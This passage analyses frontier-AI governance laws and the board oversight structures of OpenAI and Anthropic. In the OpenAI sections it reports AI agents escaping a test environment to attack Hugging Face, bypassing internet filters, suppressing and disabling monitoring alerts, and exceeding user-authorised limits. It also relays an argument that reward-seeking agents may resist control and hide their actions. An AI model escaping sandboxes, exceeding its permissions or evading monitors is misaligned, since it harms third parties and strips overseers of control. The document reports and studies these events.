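California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the first of the binding laws and took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on their websites and follow it. The framework describes the company's approach to ten subjects, including setting danger thresholds, applying safeguards, using outside assessors and responding to incidents.

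One of the ten items is "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". This is the law's entire governance provision, and it doesn't mention a board. A company could comply by describing a committee of executives or a compliance officer. Another item covers how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. That comes close to covering decision authority, but a company can describe its review without naming who makes the decision.

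The law is strongest on false statements. A large developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its own framework, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a framework says the board's safety committee reviews every major release, skipping a review becomes a legal problem. The same rule gives lawyers a reason to promise less, because a framework that mentions "appropriate senior review" is almost impossible to breach.

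Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and justify the removal. Some information goes only to the state. Developers report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and large developers also send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public records law.

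The law mentions directors in its whistleblower section. A large developer must have a channel through which employees who work on catastrophic risk can anonymously report a serious danger to the public or a breach of the law. The company must share these reports, and its responses to them, with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, though it need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it. This duty to inform the board addresses Blue Bell's failure more directly than the published framework does. Under such a rule, a laboratory technician who saw the listeria results could have reached the directors without going through the plant manager. The public never learns what the reports contain or how many there were. Connecticut has also passed a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection, according to *United States*, a summary of the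 new state rules by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. After amendments the governor negotiated, it largely follows California's model, with a published framework that covers internal governance practices in similarly general terms. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days. The state has also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The office could affect boards more than the law's wording does, because financial supervisors are used to asking companies who is responsible for what.

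The effect of these laws depends heavily on how officials apply them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. On governance, California could let each company decide how much detail is enough, or treat a framework as incomplete if it names no responsible person.

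### Illinois and the yearly audit

Illinois has gone further than the other states by making outside audits compulsory. Tam reports that under Senate Bill 315, independent auditors will check developers' compliance every year from 2028. The signatories of the White House Accord agreed to have an auditor voluntarily.

A compliance audit could be the most useful of these measures for learning about boards, if auditors test governance as well as technical safeguards. Auditors can routinely ask for board minutes, which outsiders rarely see. If a company claims that a committee reviews each new model, the auditor can compare the committee's meeting dates with the release dates. That would test the claim, which the software that counted climate disclosures could not do.

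Desai's questions about competence and conflicts of interest also apply to mandatory audits. In autumn 2026, California passed laws that set up a process for validating AI auditors, and Crowell & Moring connects these laws with the accord's outside auditor. An auditor validated in California could presumably also work in Illinois, if Illinois accepts the qualification.

Congress has several proposals before it, including the FRONTIER Act, which would combine risk management, corporate governance and outside evaluation. None of the federal bills had become law when Tam wrote.

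### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU gives the most precise account of who should do what. Its AI Act binds companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risk of harm on a very large scale. Companies can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the Act.

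The safety chapter divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts and places each at a level of the company:

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who would normally hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A committee of the supervisory board, or another independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products |
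| Support and monitoring | Helping with risk assessments and watching how they go | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
| Assurance | Telling the supervisory body whether the process is adequate | Internal audit, with outside assessors where appropriate |

A company that follows this pattern, to the extent its risks require, can presume that it has met the measure. Smaller companies may give oversight to a single director. Signatories also commit to giving the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. This commitment is sensible because a chief risk officer cannot test a model without computing power.

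The code separates the executive who owns the risk from the executive who monitors it. A head of research who wants to finish a training run should not also assess whether it is safe to continue. The accord does not require this separation for the internal checking team, so a company could place that team under the same head of research. Like the accord, the code calls for oversight of a process. It does not require the European committee to approve a model before release.

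Under the code, signatories disclose mainly to the regulator. Each signatory writes a safety and security framework that describes how it has allocated the four responsibilities, and gives the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework. It must publish a summary only if, and to the extent that, publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it may remove sensitive commercial information from that summary. A developer could therefore name its oversight committee to the AI Office and omit it from the public version.

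California's law may unintentionally make some of this public. It requires developers to publish a framework, and a developer that operates in both California and Europe has a reason to write one framework for both. If that framework uses the European headings, readers in California would learn who holds each responsibility. The developer could also keep two documents and publish the vaguer one.

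Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that breaches the AI Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $100 billion in revenue, the maximum is $3 billion, three thousand times the Californian penalty for a single violation. Because the fine is for breaching the Act, a signatory that departed from the code's division of responsibilities could try to show that it had complied with the Act in another way.

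### What listed companies already tell investors

Since 2010, Item 407(h) of the SEC's Regulation S-K has required American listed companies to describe in their proxy statements the extent of the board's role in overseeing risk, such as how the board carries out that work, and how that role affects the board's leadership structure. When it adopted the rule, the SEC suggested that companies might also explain whether the people who manage risk day to day report directly to the board or to a committee. The SEC had this requirement in mind when it argued in 2026 that its climate item on boards was redundant.

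The rule covers risk in general, so a company need not mention AI or any other particular risk. A typical answer assigns financial risk to the audit committee, pay risk to the compensation committee and everything else to the full board. A listed company that trains frontier models could satisfy the rule by adding "artificial intelligence" to the audit committee's list. Investors would learn which committee handles AI, but not how often it discusses the subject or what it can stop. Because a false proxy statement can lead to lawsuits, companies have a reason to be accurate but also vague, as they do under SB 53.

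Private companies don't file proxy statements with the SEC. A company selling shares to the public for the first time files an S-1, which does not require the risk-oversight description, though many companies include one. Anthropic has published a prospectus for a share sale, and the rule would apply to it once it was listed and asked its stockholders to vote.

In 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies disclose how their boards oversee the deployment of AI, according to Crowell & Moring. This would cover both a bank that uses a chatbot to answer customers and the company that built the chatbot. It would probably produce thousands of short paragraphs, much as the TCFD's board question did. "Deployment" would also leave out the training run, when a frontier developer makes some of its most consequential decisions.

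The table covers the measures already in force and those due by January 2027.

| Instrument | Duty on the board or company | What the public sees | What only officials see | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Controls, checking team, outside auditor, independent board committee | Nothing required, though companies agreed to announce a process for controls | Nothing required | None, apart from possible FTC action over broken promises |
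| California SB 53 | Governance practices of the company's choice; quarterly whistleblower reports to directors | Framework, with redactions | Incident reports; summaries of internal-use risk | Attorney general, up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Governance practices of the company's choice | Framework, with redactions | Incident reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU Code of Practice | Oversight by a board committee or other independent body; separate ownership, monitoring and assurance | Summary of the framework, where necessary | Full framework, including who holds each responsibility | Fines under the AI Act, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
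| SEC proxy rule | None | Board's role in overseeing risk in general | Nothing extra | SEC action and stockholder lawsuits over false statements |

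## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI has given a board committee, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the power to hold back a model. Neither the American laws on frontier AI nor the White House Accord requires companies to do this. Much of what the public knows about the committee comes from commitments OpenAI made to two state attorneys general in October 2025.

### From the charity to the company

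OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity and later added a for-profit arm to raise money from investors. In October 2025 it turned that arm into OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company legally committed to a public purpose as well as to its stockholders. The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed those of California, where it is headquartered, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, not to oppose the change. Both agreed, subject to conditions.

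Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's board alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them, as long as the Foundation holds a special class of shares. The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, amend its governance guidelines or sell the business. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most paid work, benefits all of humanity.

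The power to replace a board means little if the same people sit on both boards. When the restructuring closed, every Foundation director also sat on the PBC's board except Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who chairs the SSC. Delaware gave OpenAI a year to have at least two Foundation directors, including the SSC's chair, who did not sit on the PBC's board (Delaware News, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). California calls for one "current" Foundation director besides Kolter to serve only on the Foundation's board, which on a literal reading means someone who was already a director in October 2025. A new recruit would satisfy Delaware but perhaps not California.

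A majority of the PBC's directors must be independent, though the PBC's board decides who qualifies. Directors who sit on both boards receive annual training from the PBC's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers on where their duties lie.

The most unusual condition is that, on safety and security matters, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission and not the financial interests of stockholders. Not for Private Gain, a campaign that had fought OpenAI's original plan, called the outcome contrary to the charitable mission but a substantial improvement on that plan in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). A year later, the campaign still considered this rule the most important of the twenty concessions that the two states had obtained (Not for Private Gain, 2026). The rule's weakness is that someone has to decide which matters are about safety. Directors who want to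 bring a launch forward to beat a rival could call it a commercial question and weigh the revenue.

### What the committee can stop

OpenAI formed the SSC in May 2024 with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. Altman left that September and Kolter became chair, with Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman as the other members. If the membership stayed the same until the restructuring, three of the four members also sat on the board of the company they were overseeing. These three would have known the business well, but they would also have wanted the launches they reviewed to succeed.

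Under the memorandum, the SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board, not the PBC's. It can require the PBC to reduce risks by measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model passes the company's own risk thresholds. It can therefore stop a release without showing that managers broke a rule.

The SSC also has an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. This is stronger than a right to object, because managers must wait for the committee's approval before a release instead of going ahead unless it objects in time. The memorandum ties the right to the "current practice" before the restructuring, without describing that practice, and leaves the details to a contract between the Foundation and the PBC. OpenAI had to give the contract to the attorney general but did not have to publish it.

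It is less clear whether the SSC can stop a training run. The committee oversees safety processes for "model development and deployment", and development includes training, so the approval right could reasonably cover a decision to start or continue a dangerous run. But the memorandum never mentions training runs, and the only halt it mentions is to a release. A company lawyer could argue that training is research, which managers control. The Foundation's board could win such a dispute by replacing the PBC's directors, but that is a drastic way to stop a run that may finish within weeks.

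OpenAI's worst known incidents in 2026 happened before release, while it was training or testing models or letting its own staff use them. When the attorneys general negotiated these terms, they probably expected the danger to come at release.

The SSC's information depends partly on Kolter's right to attend all meetings of the PBC's board and its committees as an observer, and to receive whatever the board receives on safety. This protects him from exclusion, but if managers tell the PBC's directors nothing, as happened at Blue Bell, he learns nothing from them either. The Foundation can also call on the PBC's staff, models and research free of charge when it reasonably needs them for its mission, and its board decides any disagreement with the PBC about what is reasonable. The SSC could therefore try to borrow engineers and computing power to run its own tests.

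OpenAI must warn California's attorney general before it materially changes the SSC's authority, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute about the memorandum. The state can protect the committee's powers but can't make the committee use them. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the Foundation's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that the Foundation had ever imposed its values on the business.

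### Who decides by default

Below the boards, managers follow OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm. Under the April 2025 version, a panel of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews whether a model's safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides whether to release the model. The SSC can review that decision and demand information, and the board can reverse it. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules, so some of these steps may have changed.

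Under this design, Altman has decision authority unless the SSC or the board intervenes. If the Safety Advisory Group advises against a release and Altman disagrees, the SSC can stop the release, but it needs to learn of the disagreement before the launch. If it saw only the final decision, it would not know that Altman had overruled a warning.

### November 2023

The charity's board has used its strongest power against management once, on 17 November 2023, when four of its six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave the public almost no detail. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered them jobs. The company announced an agreement for Altman's return late on 21 November, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

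According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, a review by the law firm WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their discretion in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct had not required his removal. The decision failed because OpenAI's value lay largely in employees who could leave, and they had heard no convincing reason for the dismissal. The directors' failure to explain it probably hurt them more than any gap in their legal powers.

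Weissman's remark therefore needs a small correction, since the charity did once try to impose its judgement on the business. Holding back a model should be easier than dismissing a popular chief executive, because everyone keeps their job and the company can release the model later. But a long delay could also cost employees and investors a lot of money, and both groups organised quickly when the directors dismissed the chief executive in 2023.

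### The Hugging Face breach

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack. OpenAI told the public the next day.

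The public record does not appear to show when managers told the SSC about their agents' behaviour. By OpenAI's chronology, managers did not know about it until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, so they could not have reported it earlier. If they learned of it from the victim, the weakness was in the company's monitoring, and more frequent committee meetings would not have helped.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that behaved in unwanted ways during limited internal use. The company's existing tests had not caught this behavior. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. The summary of the post uses "we" for these decisions and names no executive or committee.

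### Pauses, Astra and the shelved model

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest risk level in its framework. The 2025 framework requires adequate safeguards for a model at that level during development as well as before release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes the steps that followed. For two weeks, the company paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares models for deployment, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It formally placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September and began releasing it to selected customers on 3 September.

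Later that month OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), attributed the pause to an agent that bypassed internet filters on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. A September Associated Press report instead attributed it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. On 28 September Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits its users had authorised.

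The table compares these decisions with the one halt that the memorandum expressly mentions.

| Decision in 2026 | Does the express power to halt a release cover it? |
|---|---|
| Pausing and restoring staff access to the long-running model (by 20 July) | Only if internal use counts as release |
| Pausing reinforcement learning and delaying the largest run (August) | No |
| Releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers (3 September) | Yes |
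| Pausing other training, evaluation and tool use (late September) | No |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra (reported 28 September) | Yes |

OpenAI announced the pauses in the company's name, so readers can't tell from the announcements whether Altman ordered the pauses, the PBC's board voted for them or the SSC demanded them. Naming the person or body that decided would have taken one more clause and given nothing useful to a competitor or a hacker.

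If the approval right works as the memorandum describes, the SSC either approved Astra's release or chose not to block it. The formal designation came only two days before the release, but the warning of 7 August gave the committee nearly four weeks to review the evidence. It is unknown whether the committee asked for changes or whether any member objected.

If managers shelved GPT-6.1 Astra themselves, OpenAI's internal tests can stop a commercially valuable model without the board's help. If the SSC required them to, this would be the first known use of its power over a release, and a good answer to Weissman. The public cannot tell which happened, so the decision is not yet evidence for or against the committee.

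### Who runs preparedness

For several years a single preparedness team at OpenAI assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Constantin (2026) repeated the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, then updated the article after OpenAI objected. A spokesperson said the team still existed, with research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

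The two accounts overlap more than the headlines suggest. In both, different people are in charge of different risks. The accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. Specialists may work better close to the engineers who build each safeguard. But a model that can both write malware and plan its own research raises questions that span more than one risk, and someone has to combine the answers for the SSC, a job that OpenAI says belongs to Jain.

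According to Constantin, OpenAI had not previously named the executive to whom this work reports. OpenAI named the executive to correct a news story, whereas the TCFD suggested that companies routinely disclose this information for climate risk.

### Paul Christiano joins the committee

On 9 September Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, announced that he was joining the Foundation's board and the SSC. According to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, advises the US government on technology and will attend the PBC's board as a non-voting observer. He joined seven weeks before Delaware's deadline for a second Foundation director outside the PBC's board, and he appears to fill that place. It is less certain that he also fills the place in California's memorandum, because the memorandum uses the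 word "current".

Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He said the numbers convey his beliefs and are not the output of a model. He argues that AI systems may soon do all the work of AI research, with each improvement producing more and better automated researchers, so progress could become extremely fast. He thinks this could take anywhere from several months to several years. He also argues that because developers train agents to get as much reward as they can, an agent could come to resist human control and hide what it has done if that earns more reward. He thinks recent incidents suggest that this danger is no longer only theoretical.

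He did not think the industry, OpenAI included, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if the company "rises to the occasion", and he listed slowing development among the things a developer could do. He also wrote that he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices by joining.

A director who puts the chance of catastrophe at 15% within three years has an obvious reason to use a veto, but he is one member of a committee and cannot vote on the PBC's board. Christiano asked the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". This standard is sensible, but outsiders can apply it far more easily to OpenAI's models than to the SSC, because they cannot see what part the committee played in the decisions of August and September.

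### The letter from three dismissed employees

In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. A week later, the three wrote to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they were ostensibly dismissed for inappropriately sharing information during outside safety work. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny acting outside the norms of their jobs.

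They answer several allegations. They deny leaking the information behind a press article on new model designs that would be harder to monitor, and write that the article harmed their own work. Tomek Korbak was the contact for METR, a research organisation that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and he maintains that he followed the company's policies while it was still writing them. Mikita Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, and says he was discussing this work with board members and senior executives. Jasmine Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove the access, that it failed to do so, and that she reported the mistake within minutes of opening a sensitive message.

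The letter is one side's account. OpenAI has good reason to protect confidential material, and a well-meaning employee can still be careless with it. But the SSC could check much of the letter's account, such as the date of Wang's request to IT and who knew about Balesni's outside discussions. The three also mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

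They asked OpenAI to give outside evaluators the access that Altman had promised in September, to keep its models monitorable, and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They did not ask for their jobs back. Their main concern was that colleagues were now afraid to speak. This matters for oversight because the SSC gets much of its information from the people who run the tests. California's whistleblower law gives employees an anonymous channel that reaches the directors every quarter, but a worried researcher is more likely to talk to someone first.

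Staff opinion may also have changed since 2023. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition to pace the development of frontier AI. If the SSC held back a model now, it might have employee support that the directors lacked in 2023.

### The embedded assessors

On 12 September, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. The first agreements followed on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI also presented them as support for its commitments under the White House Accord. The four assessors have quite different jobs:

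| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; restricted contact with staff |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; a second assessment still needs an agreed scope |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
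| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential to the agreement. Under the terms thezvi quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learned from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

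Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messaging system and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee not on Apollo's approved list approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

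Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessing teams and chooses which staff they may meet. The article discloses that the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the terms it describes broadly match Apollo's. Four months is a real improvement on the six days that, according to the article, outside researchers had on site to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Those researchers also relied heavily on AI agents to read the material.

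Goodfire is the hardest of the four to regard as an auditor. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Goodfire's work may well make models safer, but it resembles consulting for OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI's terms include a procedure for oversight and dispute resolution, but its value depends on who makes the final decision. The SSC would be a natural choice, because its chair has no seat on the PBC's board and it can require the company to act. An appeal to the head of safety would go to the executive whose work the assessors are examining. Boise State Public Radio's report mentions a process for getting OpenAI's statements on things assessors have learned informally, but does not identify who settles disputes. Apollo's strongest remedy is to tell readers what OpenAI would not confirm.

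The assessors are testing models, training and monitoring. As thezvi notes, none of them is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, so their reports are unlikely to show whether the SSC received the right information or acted on it. The follow-up that OpenAI and Transluce intend for early 2027 comes closest, because it would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

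### California sues

Also on 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta, who had signed off on the restructuring a year earlier, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant alongside the PBC. It alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of trouble in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack and has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. The complaint quotes, without naming him, the warning about loss of control from Christiano, who sits on the Foundation's board.

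In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published. On 16 September, the company had also adopted a framework for disclosing such incidents. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* quotes its promise to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". No court has ruled on the allegations.

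The 2025 memorandum entitles Bonta's office to meet quarterly with senior PBC staff and twice a year with members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee, but it does not mention meetings with the SSC. By suing, the state can ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over documents, which could include the SSC's minutes. Those minutes would show when the SSC heard about the attack and what it did, as Blue Bell's minutes did for listeria. A settlement could keep the SSC's minutes private.

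### What OpenAI's publications answer

OpenAI's public documents answer some of the climate-reporting questions about boards and management well. The first question is who oversees the risk, and the memorandum names the SSC and its chair. It also describes part of the committee's mandate, including the power to halt a release even when the company's own thresholds would allow it. A company could report that it had a safety committee without disclosing such a power. Two SSC members, Kolter and Christiano, are AI researchers, so the committee has expertise that does not come from management.

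OpenAI's disclosure is much weaker on frequency. In September 2024, OpenAI wrote in *An update on our safety & security practices* that the SSC would receive "regular reports" on the technical assessment of models. Thousands of companies also describe their climate briefings as "regular". OpenAI could reveal far more, without endangering anyone, by publishing the number of SSC meetings in 2026 and the dates of those that discussed the Hugging Face attack and Astra.

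OpenAI has published a rule on trade-offs but no examples. The rule bars its directors from weighing stockholders' returns against safety, but delaying a safer product can also harm the mission, and the directors presumably argue about that. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra would be a good example to include in the annual public report on the mission that the memorandum requires from the PBC.

Readers can now identify management's head of safety, its Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive's default authority, but they know less about how reliably bad news reaches senior managers and the SSC. The Associated Press reports that in early October OpenAI disclosed that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This matters for the SSC because its information depends on managers, who in turn depend on that monitoring software.

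A share sale could fill one of the larger gaps in disclosure. Constantin's article describes the preparedness changes as part of streamlining before OpenAI offers shares to the public. An S-1 normally includes a company's founding documents and material contracts as exhibits, and the contract that gives the SSC its approval right would probably be one of them. Companies can redact some confidential terms, but even a partly redacted copy might show whether managers need the SSC's approval before they start a training run.

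## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and board safety committee

Anthropic has already gone public, which OpenAI is reportedly preparing to do. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it develops the Claude models. The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the SEC on 26 October and an amended version on 2 November. It priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, and they began trading on the Nasdaq the next day. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

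Investors who buy shares can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in the company's registration statement, and directors can be personally liable unless they took reasonable care to check it. Lawyers therefore review every sentence, which tends to make the text accurate, cautious and long. thezvi, who read Anthropic's S-1 closely, considers such filings mostly repetitious boilerplate with a few parts that matter a lot. In Anthropic's, several of those parts concern who controls the company.

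### Five classes of stock

At a company with one class of stock, an investor with 10% of the shares has 10% of the votes. Anthropic has five classes, which Lichtenberg (2026) calls an alphabet soup in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
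| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |
| F | Founder LLC, which the seven co-founders own (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the board | No |

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in 2023. It has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Their Class T share has no expiry date and lets them remove the directors they elect.

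The founders' Class F share decides almost every other stockholder vote, including the election of every director the trust does not choose. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder has one vote inside the LLC, so four of the seven can direct 50.1% of the company's votes. If the founders can't reach a majority, the LLC must cast its votes in the same proportions as the Class A holders. With three founders left in the LLC, two would control the company's general votes, and the Class F share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

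The founders' voting power does not depend on how much of the company they own. Their holdings, as listed by Financial Express, total about 1.7 billion Class A shares, roughly a tenth of Anthropic counting shares that employees and others have yet to receive. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them together with about 2% of the company and still 50.1% of the votes. Anthropic told investors in the filing that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of stockholder votes.

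### Who fills the seven seats

Anthropic's board has seven seats. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, worked out who had elected each director on the board shortly before the share sale, mainly from the certificate of incorporation. Common stockholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, who also chairs the board. Holders of preferred stock, the kind that private investors usually buy, had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. By elimination, it had also elected Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

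With one seat empty, the board had six directors, three of them elected by the trust, so it could split evenly. Under the certificate then in force, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. The trust had the right to elect a majority, but for at least four months its directors made up only half the board. loops urged the trustees to fill the seat.

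The share sale changed who controls the other three board seats. None of the five share classes is preferred stock, so the founders now appear to control the seat that private investors used to fill, along with the two that the Amodeis hold.

Accounts of the seventh seat differ. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors. thezvi agrees that the trust's directors are a majority, but calls one of their seats "trickier" than the rest. If someone besides the trustees has a say in who holds that seat, the trust alone chooses three directors, the founders choose three, and the seventh director would decide any dispute between the two groups.

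### How the trustees could stop a model

When former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke joined the trust in June 2026, Anthropic described the trust as a check on how it develops and deploys AI. The trustees cannot veto development or deployment decisions. They also cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* concluded from the 2026 filing. In December 2023, a spokesperson told a reporter for TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee.

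If the trustees thought a finished model was too dangerous to release, they would first ask the directors they had elected to oppose the release. If those directors refused, the trustees could remove them and elect others. The new majority could order managers to hold the model back, or replace the chief executive if he did not comply. At OpenAI, by contrast, the Safety and Security Committee can itself require a halt to a release.

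The trustees would probably not replace four directors to delay a launch by three weeks, but their power to do so may still influence the directors, who know who elected them and why. TheWrap's article made this point when the trust had filled only one seat.

The trustees also have to learn of a danger in time to act. According to loops, the certificate entitled them to advance notice of some actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares. An ordinary launch, in which customers use a model that stays on Anthropic's servers, is not obviously a transfer. For notice of launches, the trustees have to rely on the company's safety policy, which the board can change.

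### Who can overrule the trustees

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it disclosed that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. It did not publish the size of the supermajority, so outsiders could not tell whether a few large investors could abolish the trust. loops found no override in the 2026 certificate. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trustees' consent, so loops concluded that any override had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public in early October.

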